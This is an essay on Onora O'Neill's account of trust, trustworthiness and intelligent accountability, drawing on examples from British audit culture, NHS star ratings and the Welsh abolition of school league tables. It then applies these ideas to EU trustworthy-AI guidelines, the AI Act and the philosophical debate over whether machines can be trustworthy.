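# Onora O'Neill on trustworthiness and intelligent accountability, and their use in AI assurance

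## Trust and trustworthiness in O'Neill's work

Onora O'Neill, born in Northern Ireland in 1941, is a moral philosopher in the tradition of Immanuel Kant and a crossbench (non-party) member of the House of Lords. She has also run institutions of the kind she writes about, as head of Newnham College, Cambridge, from 1992 to 2006 and president of the British Academy from 2005 to 2009 (Reisz, 2020, *Onora O'Neill*). In 2002 she gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, an annual series of radio talks, under the title *A Question of Trust*. Two ideas from those lectures, the distinction between trust and trustworthiness and the call for "intelligent accountability", now appear in arguments about how to check artificial intelligence. By intelligent accountability she meant giving an account to independent people with the time and experience to judge it.

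When O'Neill gave the lectures, many commentators in Britain held that the public no longer trusted ministers, police, hospitals or companies, that the public was right, and that the remedy was tighter control and fuller disclosure. She doubted both the diagnosis and the remedy. O'Neill (2002) observed in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* that people who tell pollsters they distrust these bodies still drink tap water, call the police when trouble threatens and get cross when a hospital delays their operation. Some of this reliance is forced, and she granted that what people do when they have no alternative is poor evidence of either trust or mistrust. But anyone who seriously mistrusts tap water can boil it or buy bottled water, and few people refuse conventional medicine. She concluded that Britain had a "culture of suspicion", but that there was no good evidence that people had actually stopped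 placing trust.

### Two things that can come apart

For O'Neill, to trust is to rely on another's claims or commitments without a guarantee. Trust is given or withheld by the person relying, while trustworthiness belongs to the person or institution relied on. They are trustworthy in a given matter if they are honest, competent and reliable in it, whether or not anybody notices. In the British Academy briefing *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), O'Neill explains reliability as being consistently honest and competent.

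Trust can therefore be deserved or undeserved, and people can give it or withhold it in either case. A patient who trusts a competent family doctor to treat a sore throat gives trust that is deserved. Savers who avoid a bank that makes too many mistakes and cannot answer sensible questions are right to withhold trust, because the bank has not earned it. Bernard Madoff's investors, including professionals who should have known better, handed billions to a man who did not deserve their trust, and he kept the fraud going for almost two decades. Parents who refused the MMR vaccine (against measles, mumps and rubella) made the opposite mistake. They wrongly believed the injection was riskier than the disease, so they withheld trust that it deserved and exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

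A campaign for "more trust" might have helped the parents, but it would also have brought Madoff more money. In her TEDx talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill therefore rejected rebuilding trust as an aim: "Intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim."

### The argument for aiming at trustworthiness

O'Neill gives the fullest statement of this reasoning in *What makes a Good Auditor?*, a 2009 lecture at Gresham College in London. She argues that an institution has no direct way to obtain trust, because other people decide whether to give it. Trust is valuable to the person who places it only if it is well placed, though she notes that misplaced trust is worth a good deal to people who deceive others. Placing trust well requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability in a particular matter, such as whether A's car was damaged in the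 way A claims, or whether B will keep a promise to pay for the repair. Judging whether B will keep that promise doesn't require judging B's whole character. An institution that wants trust should therefore be trustworthy in what it claims and undertakes, and should give outsiders evidence they can use to judge whether it is.

Advertisers and con artists produce trust directly all the time, and the traitors, embezzlers and forgers on O'Neill's own list cultivate trust and then breach it. This weakens the claim that trust cannot be produced directly. The argument depends more on the claim that trust does the truster no good when someone has manufactured it without regard to whether it is deserved.

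In daily life, people can easily gather evidence about whom to trust by talking, asking a few questions, seeing what happens and revising their judgments. With strangers, opaque institutions and specialist expertise, they have to rely on indirect signs. For example, a shopper who knows little about computers can still judge the specification, the brand and the guarantee. O'Neill treats audit as another source of such signs, but thinks that much of it is a poor one.

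Simion and Willard-Kyle (2024) argue that trust does not always need positive evidence. Where a norm in force requires someone to do something, others may trust that person by default to do it, unless they have reason for doubt. This fits much of what O'Neill herself describes. Few people, for example, investigate whether a driver will stop at a red light. It fits less well where reasons for doubt are already circulating, or where an outsider cannot tell whether the norm is really in force, as is common with a bank or a ministry. O'Neill's evidence requirement is probably too strong as an account of all trust, but it seems about right for the institutions she had in view.

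### Why polls do not supply the evidence

O'Neill objects that opinion polls about trust record attitudes to types of people. In 2007, for example, the polling company Ipsos MORI found that 90% of respondents in the UK generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists to do so. Politicians scored close to journalists, and professors close to doctors. Respondents must give one answer for all journalists, however varied their experience of them. Someone deciding whether to let a particular surgeon operate has to distinguish between cases, which requires knowing something about that surgeon. Such a judgement can be poor if it ignores the evidence, whereas attitudes don't depend on evidence, which makes them easy to measure but not much use.

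O'Neill also argues that other people's attitudes are no substitute for evidence. Her reply to the claim that 50,000 consumers of a biscuit cannot be wrong is that "they jolly well can!" She later allowed an exception in a note to *Trust and Accountability in a Digital Age* (2019), where she says consumer rankings can help if a representative sample has responded to standardised products. Biscuits are standardised in this sense, but surgeons and newspapers vary.

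It would be better to measure trustworthiness itself, but O'Neill points out that the untrustworthy have to hide what they are, since a false promise that anyone could detect would fail. No survey design removes this obstacle. Famous scandals such as Enron show that particular auditors failed, but not how common such failure is or whether it is growing.

O'Neill does not always keep to her own scepticism about polls. In the Gresham lecture she called it startling that polls showed trust declining over twenty or thirty years of stricter accountability, and she took this as a sign that the remedy was wrong. By 2017 she was writing that poll results had changed little. If polls capture attitudes only loosely tied to conduct, a fall in reported trust can show that the reforms missed a target their advocates had set, but not that stricter accountability made people less willing to rely on institutions.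 In the Reith Lectures, O'Neill more carefully argued only that the reforms had missed this target.

### Deception, secrecy and active checking

O'Neill thinks reformers should try to reduce deception, which makes it hard to place trust well, rather than treat low trust itself as the problem. Deception is intentional, so a passer-by who gives wrong directions by mistake misleads a stranger without deceiving them. Deceivers exempt themselves from an obligation they rely on everyone else to keep, which is a clearly Kantian idea. Secrecy need not undermine trust. Close relatives trust each other without fully disclosing their finances or love lives, and patients confide in doctors because doctors will not pass on what they hear.

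O'Neill takes transparency to mean only putting content in the public domain, which ends secrecy but may not reduce deception. It can also make judgement harder. Readers are overwhelmed by unsorted material, and copying and reformatting separate claims from their authors until nobody can tell who stands behind them. People also write more cautiously when they know their words will become public, so a head teacher's reference becomes bland and the employer learns little from it. C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that close monitoring can have a worse effect. Instead of inventing reasons for the public, experts may start acting only on reasons that outsiders can follow, and so stop using their expertise.

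O'Neill gives examples of these mechanisms but does not measure how often they operate. She also concedes that some secrecy supports deception, which matters more than she acknowledges. By her own account, the untrustworthy must hide what they are, so a deceiver needs secrecy, even though secrecy may be innocent in a family or a consulting room. It would be better to distinguish secrecy that leaves a claim open to checking from secrecy that removes the means of checking it.

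In the positive half of her proposal, O'Neill argues that people place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a particular source and check that source's truthfulness and reliability. They ask questions, follow up, and see whether what was promised happens. Socrates declined to write because written words reach people who cannot question their author, and O'Neill thinks this worry applies even more to broadcasting and the internet. Citing a favourite website is not active checking, and neither is counting the sources that agree, because sources borrow from one another.

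Anyone can check a weather forecast by waiting a day, but a parent deciding about a vaccine cannot wait and see. Consent procedures exist for such cases, and they work only if the person consenting can assess what the doctor or seller has told them. In the Gresham lecture, O'Neill describes how medical consent often fails this test. Doctors must give patients forms that many cannot understand, and the signature protects the doctor from liability. She mentions American hospital dramas in which one doctor yells to another, "Doctor, have you consented her?" A simpler, honest account would give patients a better basis for deciding, but it would not meet the standards now required.

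### The four tests of intelligent openness

The best-known statement of what checkable disclosure requires is the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on research data by a working group of eleven that included O'Neill, with the geologist Geoffrey Boulton in the chair. The group held that merely disclosing data has very little value, and cited a 2006 chapter of O'Neill's on transparency and the ethics of communication in support. It recommended "intelligent openness", which sets four tests:

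- Accessible: people can readily find the data, in a form they can use.
- Intelligible: those who want to understand or scrutinise the data can follow them, which means different presentations for different audiences.
- Assessable: recipients can judge what kind of claim they are dealing with, how competent and reliable its makers are, who paid for the work and what interests might have influenced it.
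- Usable: others can reuse the data, often for a new purpose, because the necessary background information comes with them.

It is hard to tell how much of this is O'Neill's own. Brian Collins, another member of the group, credits the group in *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012). But in an article for The Independent, O'Neill wrote that anyone who aims to communicate must be accessible or intelligible to the intended audience and must make the content assessable by that audience. If "accessible" and "intelligible" are counted separately, her standards cover three of the four tests. The fourth, usability, looks like the scientists' addition. A later restatement, *The birth of modern science*, adds "discoverable", which the group had included in "accessible".

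Collins notes that large-scale disclosure usually cannot meet the four tests, and that preparing data properly costs between 1 and 10% of research funding. Whether data meet the tests also depends on the audience. In May 2011 an outbreak of *E. coli* infection began in Hamburg, affecting about 4,000 people and killing more than 50. Scientists in China and Germany released a draft genome of the bacterium under an open licence. Specialists had assembled it within 24 hours and filed two dozen reports within a week. The data passed all four tests for these specialists, but a patient in Hamburg could have done nothing with the same files. On assessability, the Royal Society group acknowledged that only an expert is likely to be able to judge whether a source is scientifically competent, and that everyone else, including scientists from other fields, has to rely on peer review.

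The group also discussed a case that fits poorly with the slogan that deception, not secrecy, is the enemy of trust. Climate researchers at the University of East Anglia had failed to respond to repeated requests for the data behind their publications, and the improper release of their emails caused a public outcry. The group criticised the withholding of the data. When someone makes a public claim but withholds the evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the claimant is honest.

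### Goodwill, vigilance and proof

The philosopher Annette Baier (1991), in *Trust*, her Tanner Lectures at Princeton, understands trust differently from O'Neill. To trust is to accept vulnerability to another person's power to harm you, relying on their goodwill. The truster gives the other person discretion and agrees to wait for an account of how it was used. Baier imagines a wife who counts on her husband's fidelity because she controls the money and has reliable spies. She may be quite right to rely on him, but she does not trust him, because for Baier trust is "an alternative to vigilance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry, Baier distinguishes trust from reliance by noting that a broken alarm clock can only disappoint its owner, whereas someone who was trusted can betray. Baier (1997), in *Response to Olli Lagerspetz*, added that the truster need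 not accept vulnerability voluntarily or think about the possibility of betrayal, unlike O'Neill's saver, who weighs up a bank.

On this view, O'Neill has described well-evidenced reliance and called it trust. The encyclopedia cites her answer on goodwill, which is that people trust strangers without presuming that the strangers wish them well. Her standards also require more than regular performance, because they include honesty, which a clock doesn't have. Baier's example of a death squad whose members are wholly trustworthy to one another shows a different gap in her standards, since honest, competent and reliable work can serve an evil purpose. O'Neill leaves room for this, because she calls her three standards indispensable but says that others matter too.

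The point about vigilance is harder to answer, partly because O'Neill half agrees with it. "Where we have guarantees or proofs, we don't need to trust," she said in her Reith Lectures. She wants trust to be based on evidence, but complete evidence would make trust unnecessary, so her programme seems to lead towards a world without trust. She replies that the evidence is never complete. Auditors check accounts, examiners check candidates and the police investigate crimes, but someone can ask whether each of them is trustworthy in turn, so checking moves trust from the original claim to whoever checked it. Similarly, a patient who cannot judge an operation relies on the surgeon's explanation, and so already trusts the surgeon.

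This answers the worry that checking would abolish trust. It helps the layperson less, because they must now decide which checker to trust, and a dishonest checker has as much reason to hide its dishonesty as a dishonest bank does. It also doesn't answer Baier's point about motive. If an institution behaves well only because someone is watching, its record is weaker evidence of what it will do once the inspectors leave. In 2009 O'Neill listed motivation alongside honesty, competence and reliability among the things a truster has to judge. By 2017 she had dropped motivation from the list, and Baier's example of the wife with her spies is a good reason to put it back.

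## Intelligent accountability and the case against audit by targets

By the time O'Neill gave the Reith Lectures, Britain employed many people to check whether its institutions deserved trust. Inspectors visited schools, assessors graded university teaching, and hospitals reported on their waiting lists. She thought much of this checking damaged the work it measured and gave the public little information. She built on the work of Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, who used the term "audit explosion" for the spread of audit from company accounts to schools, hospitals and universities.

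### The audit explosion

In *Besieged by number-crunchers*, a 1994 newspaper article, Power listed environmental, value-for-money, teaching and even stress audits, and gave four causes for the growth in auditing. One in ten British graduates went into accountancy in the 1980s, and many kept their faith in audit when they moved to other jobs. Ministers had handed work to agencies and wanted a new way to control them, such as counting exam results or patients treated. Audits also offered comfort about risks that might be beyond anyone's control. Most fundamentally, people believed that society trusted professionals less than it used to. Power found this ironic because, according to the polls, the public trusted doctors and police far more than the politicians and accountants who were now checking them.

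Power also noticed that when audits fail, people usually call for more auditing and few question the practice itself. This happened after the collapse of the bank BCCI and of Robert Maxwell's business empire. Power wrote that very demanding audits are often necessary, and that without strict external oversight there are strong tendencies towards fraud and waste. But he objected that a narrow, numerical kind of audit had displaced other kinds of accountability.

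### Accountable to whom, and for what?

O'Neill took up Power's term in her third lecture, *Called to Account*, which the BBC broadcast on 17 April 2002. She asked to whom the new system made professionals accountable, and for what. The official answer was to the public, for good performance, and she disputed both parts.

In O'Neill's view, each profession has a proper aim, such as teaching pupils or caring for patients, which is different from hitting targets. A performance indicator is a figure that stands in for the quality of the work. O'Neill argued that officials choose indicators because they are easy to measure and control, and that even the people who devise them know they are surrogates. Exam passes and clear-up rates are not the only evidence of good teaching and policing. Some exams are easier to pass than others, and some crimes are easier to solve, so the figures can improve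 when the work has not.

This does harm because funding and rankings depend on the figures, so professionals cannot ignore them. A school has reason to pick the exam board with the easier papers, even if its syllabus is worse. A hospital has reason to concentrate on the procedures that shorten the waiting list fastest, and lecturers may publish too early because their department's research rating depends on it. These are perverse incentives because they reward people for improving a figure at the expense of its purpose. O'Neill added that the public then blames professionals for responding to these incentives, even though the government required them to.

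Some requirements also conflicted. Universities would soon have to admit half the age group while maintaining their standards. Hospitals had to put emergencies first, yet were criticised for postponing non-urgent operations. They could have avoided postponements with spare capacity, but the drive for efficiency had removed it. O'Neill argued that institutions in such cases have to fudge, and that professional judgement suffers.

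O'Neill thought that league tables and complaints procedures, though aimed at the public, disguised the real demands on institutions, which came from regulators, government departments, funders and the law. The published figures also did little to help outsiders. In her 2009 Gresham lecture, she pointed out that a table ranking schools by exam passes treats a pass in one subject as equal to a pass in any other, which many people doubt. Such a table is easy for parents to read only because its compilers have made assumptions that limit what anyone can learn from it.

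O'Neill supported these claims with examples and did not measure how often the damage occurs. Showing that indicators are imperfect is not enough to support her conclusion, because an imperfect indicator can still do more good than harm. Later research confirmed the problem in English hospitals. The University of York's *York research reveals problems with NHS star ratings* (2005) describes a hospital where staff deliberately "manipulated and misrepresented" data to get a better rating. Hospitals also timed cancellations to keep them out of the figures.

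### Four junior doctors

The star ratings show how little an outsider can learn from a published result. From 2001 the National Health Service (NHS) in England gave each acute hospital between zero and three stars. The third star mattered a great deal because it opened the way to "foundation" status and more freedom from government control, as BBC News reported in *Why they lost their three stars* (2004).

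The statistician David Spiegelhalter (2018), in *Making Algorithms Trustworthy*, a set of conference slides that draws on O'Neill's ideas, worked out why Addenbrooke's Hospital in Cambridge received two stars and not three. One of the many figures behind the rating was the share of junior doctors whose hours complied with the "New Deal", an agreement limiting their working time. Of 417 junior doctors, 391 complied, or 93.8%, which rounds to 94%. With four more, the calculation would have gone as follows:

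1. 395 out of 417 is 94.7%, which rounds to 95% and earns one point for junior doctors' hours.
2. That point gives the hospital a band score of 4 on the workforce indicator.
3. The total band score for "capability and capacity" rises to 21, which converts to a focus score of 2.
4. The hospital's "balanced scorecard" then comes to 5.
5. A scorecard of 5, combined with the hospital's results on the key targets, gives three stars.

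Three more doctors would not have been enough, because 394 out of 417 rounds down to 94%. If the rules had required 95% without rounding, the hospital would have needed six more doctors.

The hospital's chief executive instead attributed the missing star to delayed discharges and cancelled operations. Both explanations may be correct, since extra points elsewhere might also have raised the total. But Spiegelhalter needed "a lot of manual work" to find his explanation, which no patient choosing a hospital could have done.

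A hospital's star rating did not show how close the result was, or that compliance with an agreement on working hours could decide it. This is a more serious problem than one hospital falling just below the line, which can happen in any system with a cut-off and does not show that the ratings were useless. The stars also gave little information about some kinds of care. *Hospitals' star ratings and clinical outcomes* reports that critical-care mortality was about 4% lower in three-star trusts than in trusts with no stars, but the association was no longer significant once the researchers allowed for differences between the patients.

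Statisticians can fix part of this problem and still use indicators. For a league table of IVF clinics, Spiegelhalter describes simulating the clinics' success rates about a thousand times and ranking them each time, which gives a range of plausible ranks for each clinic. Readers can then see when a difference in rank means little, although they still have to decide whether the success rate is the right thing to measure.

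### What O'Neill proposed instead

O'Neill tentatively proposed an alternative she called "intelligent accountability". Institutions would partly govern themselves, in ways suited to their tasks, within a framework of financial and other reporting. That reporting would not be wholly standardised or relentlessly detailed, because much of what institutions have to account for is hard to measure. Those called to account would describe what they had done, including their successes and failures, to people with enough time and experience to assess the evidence and report on it. The result should be "substantive and knowledgeable independent judgement" of the work.

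External examiners in universities come close to this description. They are academics from other institutions who review a department's exams and marking. They can ask why the marks in one course look odd and judge whether the answer makes sense. O'Neill complained that they lost influence when the government introduced centrally planned assessments of teaching.

O'Neill did not say who should appoint the judges, how to pay for their time, or what should happen when they find bad work. It can also be hard to find judges who are both independent and experienced, since the people who best understand a specialty often trained and worked with the people they would be judging. And a patient cannot learn from a considered report on one hospital whether another is better. League tables, for all their faults, are meant to allow that comparison.

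### Improving conduct and informing outsiders

In 2009 O'Neill added that accountability has two purposes. It gives institutions an incentive to behave well, because a bad audit has unwelcome consequences, and it gives outsiders evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can achieve one without the other, or fail at both.

O'Neill's clearest example is the unreadable consent form. She thought the doctors who use these forms are probably trustworthy, but the signed form used to hold them to account gives patients no usable evidence of that.

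O'Neill rejected the idea of running technical audits for experts alongside simple publicity for everyone else, which she called "audit for the professionals, PR for the punters". She did not explain at length why it would fail, but one reason follows from her account of trust. If the public version cannot be traced to the audit, an untrustworthy institution can publish the same reassuring leaflet as a trustworthy one. Another reason comes from her example of school inspections. Parents who read a poor report from Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, may avoid the school, which then struggles to fill its places. Informing the public therefore changes how the school behaves, and a crude public figure will create crude incentives however good the confidential audit is.

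### Mistrust and the Bristol scandal

O'Neill's appeal to growing reports of mistrust is hard to reconcile with her own doubts about polls. It is also weak because nobody knows what the polls would have shown without the reforms. Moreover, an inspection that uncovers bad practice should make people more suspicious of the institution, and in that case falling trust would be a sign that the inspection had worked.

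The presenter of BBC Radio 4's *Taking Issue* (2002), a former inspector, disagreed with O'Neill in the week after her first lecture and defended the culture of accountability. The older system of professional self-regulation had failed badly in some places, most notoriously in children's heart surgery at Bristol, where better care might have saved babies who died. *Understanding uncertainty*, in *Plus* magazine, quotes Spiegelhalter's view that after Bristol and the murders by the family doctor Harold Shipman, the medical profession can no longer say "just leave it all to us". It adds that death rates for children's heart units are now freely available online, and that figures exist even for individual surgeons.

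Bristol is consistent with intelligent accountability, which requires independent judges and so rules out leaving surgeons to judge themselves. But it counts against O'Neill's low opinion of simple figures. A death rate is crude, because it makes hospitals that take sicker children look worse than they are, but it gives outsiders grounds to ask questions that a surgeon's colleagues may prefer not to ask. Expert judges are then better placed to find out whether the surgeon or the mix of patients explains the figure.

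Some indicators are also much closer to the purpose of the work than others. In the article *Can you rank hospitals like football teams?* on the website Understanding Uncertainty, Spiegelhalter criticised single ratings for whole hospitals, yet he thought that naming and shaming had contributed to a 60% fall in the infections MRSA and *C. difficile* over two years. A hospital can misreport infections, but if it really reduces them, its patients are better off. Switching to an easier exam can improve a school's results without benefiting its pupils.

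### What happened when Wales abolished league tables

The strongest evidence against O'Neill comes from schools. England and Wales both published secondary school performance tables from 1992. In July 2001 the new Welsh government stopped publishing them, while England carried on. *A natural experiment in school accountability* (Burgess, Wilson and Worth, 2010) used this change to test the effect of publishing the tables. The two school systems were almost identical, with the same national curriculum and comparable GCSE exams at 16, so English schools could show roughly what would have happened in Wales had the tables continued.

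Burgess and colleagues paired 193 Welsh schools with 193 similar English ones, matching them on earlier results, poverty, ethnic mix, spending, population density and local competition. They compared pupils who took GCSEs in 2000 and 2001 with those who took them from 2004 to 2008. The average GCSE score, where one point is one grade in one subject, rose from 38.6 to 42.2 in the Welsh schools and from 38.7 to 44.5 in the English ones, so the Welsh schools gained 2.2 points less. After the researchers allowed for pupils' earlier attainment and changes in the schools, the shortfall was 1.92 grades per pupil, about the difference between a B and a D in one subject. The share of Welsh pupils with at least five good passes, the figure newspapers used to rank schools, was 3.4 percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been.

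The loss was largest in the quarter of schools whose pupils had the lowest earlier attainment, at 3.2 grades per pupil, while the top quarter showed no significant effect. The researchers compared the overall loss to the effect of raising class sizes from 30 to 38.

The evidence for a loss is hard to dismiss, but its estimated size varies considerably from year to year. Burgess and colleagues found no significant effect in 2004, a loss of 3.9 grades in 2006 and a loss of 2.0 in 2008. England also introduced new vocational qualifications in 2005, two years before Wales, which might explain part of the 2006 peak. The researchers considered this effect negligible because such qualifications supplied only 4.3% of a typical English pupil's points in 2006.

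Welsh local authorities went on collecting the exam data and discussing it with schools, and inspectors kept visiting. Only the public comparison disappeared, and results suffered. This is some evidence against O'Neill's claim that the real accountability ran to officials and not to the public. But the effect was no larger where schools competed more closely for pupils, so Burgess and colleagues doubted that parental choice was the main cause. They thought it more likely that schools feared public embarrassment. If so, a table can push a school to improve without helping parents to judge it, which gives O'Neill some indirect support.

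Even so, the *Raising attainment in schools* case study for the REF, Britain's national assessment of university research, reports that some performance measures led parents to substantially better choices of school than picking at random, though others were much less useful. O'Neill's objection that outsiders cannot judge from published figures therefore holds for only some figures.

### Replies open to O'Neill

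O'Neill could answer that GCSE results are themselves an indicator, and that she would expect schools under pressure to produce more of whatever the tables count. Burgess and colleagues tried to rule out gaming by showing that average points, which newspapers did not use for ranking, fell behind about as much as the headline pass rate. This makes it unlikely that schools were merely helping borderline pupils reach five passes. It does not rule out that schools narrowed education more generally towards exams, and the researchers said they could not measure schools' broader aims or teachers' morale.

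Burgess (2011) replied in *Abolishing school league tables in Wales* that Wales had also slipped in PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds that he argued schools cannot cram for. That comparison is weaker than the one using matched schools, because many things affect a country's PISA scores. Wales reversed its policy in 2011, according to the University of Bristol's *Raising school attainment and informing parent choice*, yet the IFS, an economic research institute, reports that Welsh PISA scores reached their lowest level ever in 2022, so league tables cannot be the whole explanation. But GCSEs matter to pupils because colleges and employers ask for them, so lower grades in the poorest schools are a real loss even if teaching there became broader.

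A better reply is that Wales removed the tables without introducing the kind of accountability O'Neill wanted. The inspections that continued bore some resemblance to it, but schools might go six years between visits, long enough for standards to slip. The Welsh experiment therefore shows that tables plus inspection produced better exam results than inspection alone, but it did not test tables against frequent, well-informed visits by independent judges.

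In 2009 O'Neill said that research on which systems of accountability secure trustworthy performance would be far more useful than more surveys of trust, and that a study of a single point in time could not show this. The Welsh study followed schools for years and had a comparison group, so she has good reason to take its findings seriously. To test her proposal directly, researchers would replace published tables with regular visits from experienced outsiders at some schools, and measure what pupils had learned as well as their grades. They would also have to find out whether parents could use the visitors' reports, since better teaching alone would meet only one of her two purposes.

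## Trustworthy AI: the system, its makers or their claims

O'Neill developed her ideas for schools, hospitals and companies, and she has written very little about artificial intelligence. Her short book *A Philosopher Looks at Digital Communication* (2021) is about the norms that apply to speech online, such as honesty and respect for privacy. Its index lists only page 9 for artificial intelligence, algorithms, machine learning and autonomous vehicles.

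O'Neill said more about AI as a witness before the House of Lords Select Committee on Democracy and Digital Technologies (2019). Data protection law depends on separating personal data from other data, and she thought nobody had a criterion for doing so. Researchers could already infer personal matters from public datasets, and she expected AI to make this easier. When a member asked about search and recommendation algorithms, she replied that people do not know which algorithms chose the material they see, and said, "The algorithms are key, but at present they are regarded as proprietary." She worried more about who controls the technology, for what purpose and for whose profit, than about the technology itself.

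O'Neill also doubted that publishing codes of conduct would achieve much. She had heard that 70 or 80 codes for online communication existed, and she complained that they came with no justification and no clear account of how anyone would implement them. She was discussing social media, advertising and elections. Much of this could apply to AI, but writers who apply her account of trust to AI systems are making their own argument.

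### From trustworthiness to uptake in the European Union

In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which it defined as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines set seven requirements. People must be able to oversee a system and keep control of their own decisions. The system must be safe and technically robust, protect privacy and handle data properly, and treat different groups fairly. It should also be transparent and good for society and the environment, and someone must be accountable for it.

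In a White Paper the following year, the Commission gave an economic reason for pursuing trustworthy AI. It called lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI" and proposed an "ecosystem of trust" that would give citizens the confidence to use AI. In 2021 it proposed the AI Act, a law meant to promote uptake and deal with the risks. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations apply in stages.

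Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, trace the reasoning behind these documents, which is that people will trust AI if companies make it trustworthy, and will use it if they trust it. O'Neill's distinction casts doubt on the first step. Some parents refused the MMR vaccine although it deserved their trust, and people could likewise refuse a sound AI system. The second step is also uncertain. Laux and colleagues point out that citizens often cannot choose whether a public service uses AI, and they pay for it through their taxes either way. Their use of such a service is therefore poor evidence that they trust it.

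The Commission and O'Neill would also judge success differently. If people examined the evidence about a system and sensibly declined to use it, O'Neill would say they had refused trust intelligently, but the result would fall short of the Commission's aim of increasing uptake.

### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Under the Commission's 2021 proposal, makers of high-risk systems had to carry out a "conformity assessment" before putting them on the market. They had to meet certain requirements and show that any remaining risks were "acceptable". The Commission presented this assessment as the way to ensure a high level of trustworthiness. Laux and colleagues conclude that the Commission had equated trustworthiness with acceptable risk.

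They object that this leaves open who decides what is acceptable. It would usually be the system's developers, who have a financial interest in selling it. For many high-risk systems, developers could choose internal checks instead of an outside auditor. The proposal defined roles for providers, users, distributors and public authorities, but none for the people about whom a system makes decisions. Someone refused a benefit would depend on the software seller's judgement about risk.

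It is also unclear whether certification would increase trust. Studies find that people who trust institutions tend to accept technological risks, but Laux and colleagues note that researchers disagree about which causes which. If trust in regulators leads people to accept risks, the Act will encourage uptake only if people already trust it. If people's general attitude to the technology shapes their trust in regulators, an expert's certificate may change little.

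Laux and colleagues argue that trustworthiness requires continuing checks on both the technology and the institution using it. Dutch authorities used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, and Danish authorities profiled families to find vulnerable children. Both projects drew widespread criticism and ended. Approving the software before sale would not have settled whether the authorities were right to use it this way.

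The objection about self-assessment still applies to the Act as adopted, which lets the makers of many high-risk systems assess those systems themselves. The complaint that the Act treats trustworthiness as settled before sale is overstated, because makers must also monitor high-risk systems in use. Any regulator has to decide which risks are acceptable, but it is a mistake to call every system that poses an acceptable risk trustworthy. A product can pose an acceptable risk while its seller exaggerates what it can do, and by O'Neill's standards that seller is not trustworthy.

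Citing O'Neill, Laux and colleagues say that nobody can create trust on command, so signalling trustworthiness is the most promising way to win it. This is only part of her view, since a dishonest company can also send reassuring signals. They come closer to her view when they ask whether people trust a system as much as it deserves. They add that groups that have historically suffered discrimination may reasonably distrust signals that most people accept.

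### A hundred guidelines and no common principle

Many others besides the Commission's experts wrote guidelines. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, analysed roughly 100 distinct documents, taken from five earlier surveys with some additions. Most authors who discussed trust treated it as something to build or increase, usually so that society could enjoy the benefits of AI. Only a few warned against blind or excessive trust.

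AI ethics guidelines differ on what makes AI trustworthy. Many list transparency, while others list robustness, explainability, privacy, human oversight or compliance with the law. A few include economic growth. Reinhardt found no principle that appeared in every document, and argues that "trustworthiness" now covers everything people consider good. The guidelines also rarely cover what to do when principles conflict, as transparency and privacy can. Developers can then pick the principles that suit them, and users cannot tell which ones they picked.

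A chatbot and a medical scanner may need different qualities, so the lack of a common principle does not by itself make the idea of trustworthy AI empty. Reinhardt's finding that guidelines rarely treated the identity of a system's developer, or its training data, as relevant to trust is more worrying. Under the Royal Society's test of assessability, people need to know who is making a claim and what interests might have influenced it.

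Reinhardt also criticises the guidelines for conflating trust with trustworthiness. People trust a virtual assistant more easily if it has a human voice, but the voice is no evidence that its answers are right. The voice may even make the assistant less trustworthy, because designers should not lure people into trusting it. And a company that makes its system trustworthy to sell more may find that people still don't want it.

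This closely resembles O'Neill's distinction, but Reinhardt cites other philosophers for it. The references to O'Neill's Reith Lectures concern political trust, consent and transparency. Reinhardt cites them, for example, for the idea that transparency reduces uncertainty and so the need for trust, and for her argument that some kinds of transparency can spread mistrust.

Reinhardt concludes that AI may need "institutionalized" distrust more than trust. Democracies divide power so that one institution can stop another from abusing it, rather than relying only on citizens' trust in the government. For AI, the equivalent would be binding standards, mandatory audits and monitoring, which protect people whether or not they trust the system. Reinhardt also suspects that some calls for more trust are a way of avoiding strict laws.

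By this standard, the AI Act is better than its vocabulary suggests, because it imposes binding duties on companies. But O'Neill's criticism of audit also applies to institutionalised distrust. Mandatory checks can reward the wrong behaviour, as the hospital star ratings did, and the public still has to decide whether to trust the people who carry out the checks.

### Can a machine be trustworthy?

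The philosopher Mark Ryan thinks the phrase "trustworthy AI" is a mistake. On some accounts, including Baier's, trusting someone involves relying on their goodwill, and on others it involves holding them responsible for what they do. AI systems have no goodwill, and nobody can hold them responsible. People can still expect a system to work, but Ryan calls this reliance rather than trust. He claims that a machine is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the EU expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" for a similar reason.

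Ryan's practical worry is that calling machines trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use them. O'Neill's standards partly support him, because they include honesty, and a machine that cannot intend to deceive cannot be honest in her sense either. But an honest and competent company can be wrong about how its product behaves, so even if only people can be trustworthy, anyone relying on an AI system needs evidence about the system itself.

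Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that machines can be trustworthy. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, which does not require goodwill. In their account, a machine's obligations come from its function, which can come from its designer's intention or from history. Knives, for example, have a function that comes from history, because people keep making them as a result of earlier knives cutting things and people benefiting. If the two sources conflict, Simion and Kelp give priority to history.

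They imagine a cancer-detection system that cannot recognise ordinary tumours because of how its designers built it. It works exactly as designed, but it is not trustworthy, because such systems exist to find tumours. A system does not have to be perfect to be trustworthy, and how strong its disposition to do its job must be depends on the context.

This account can explain why the lists in AI guidelines differ. Simion and Kelp argue that a credit-scoring system should explain its decisions, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A complex diagnostic system does not need to explain its workings to patients, because they would understand little of the explanation. That seems right, but patients still need to know how often its diagnoses are correct.

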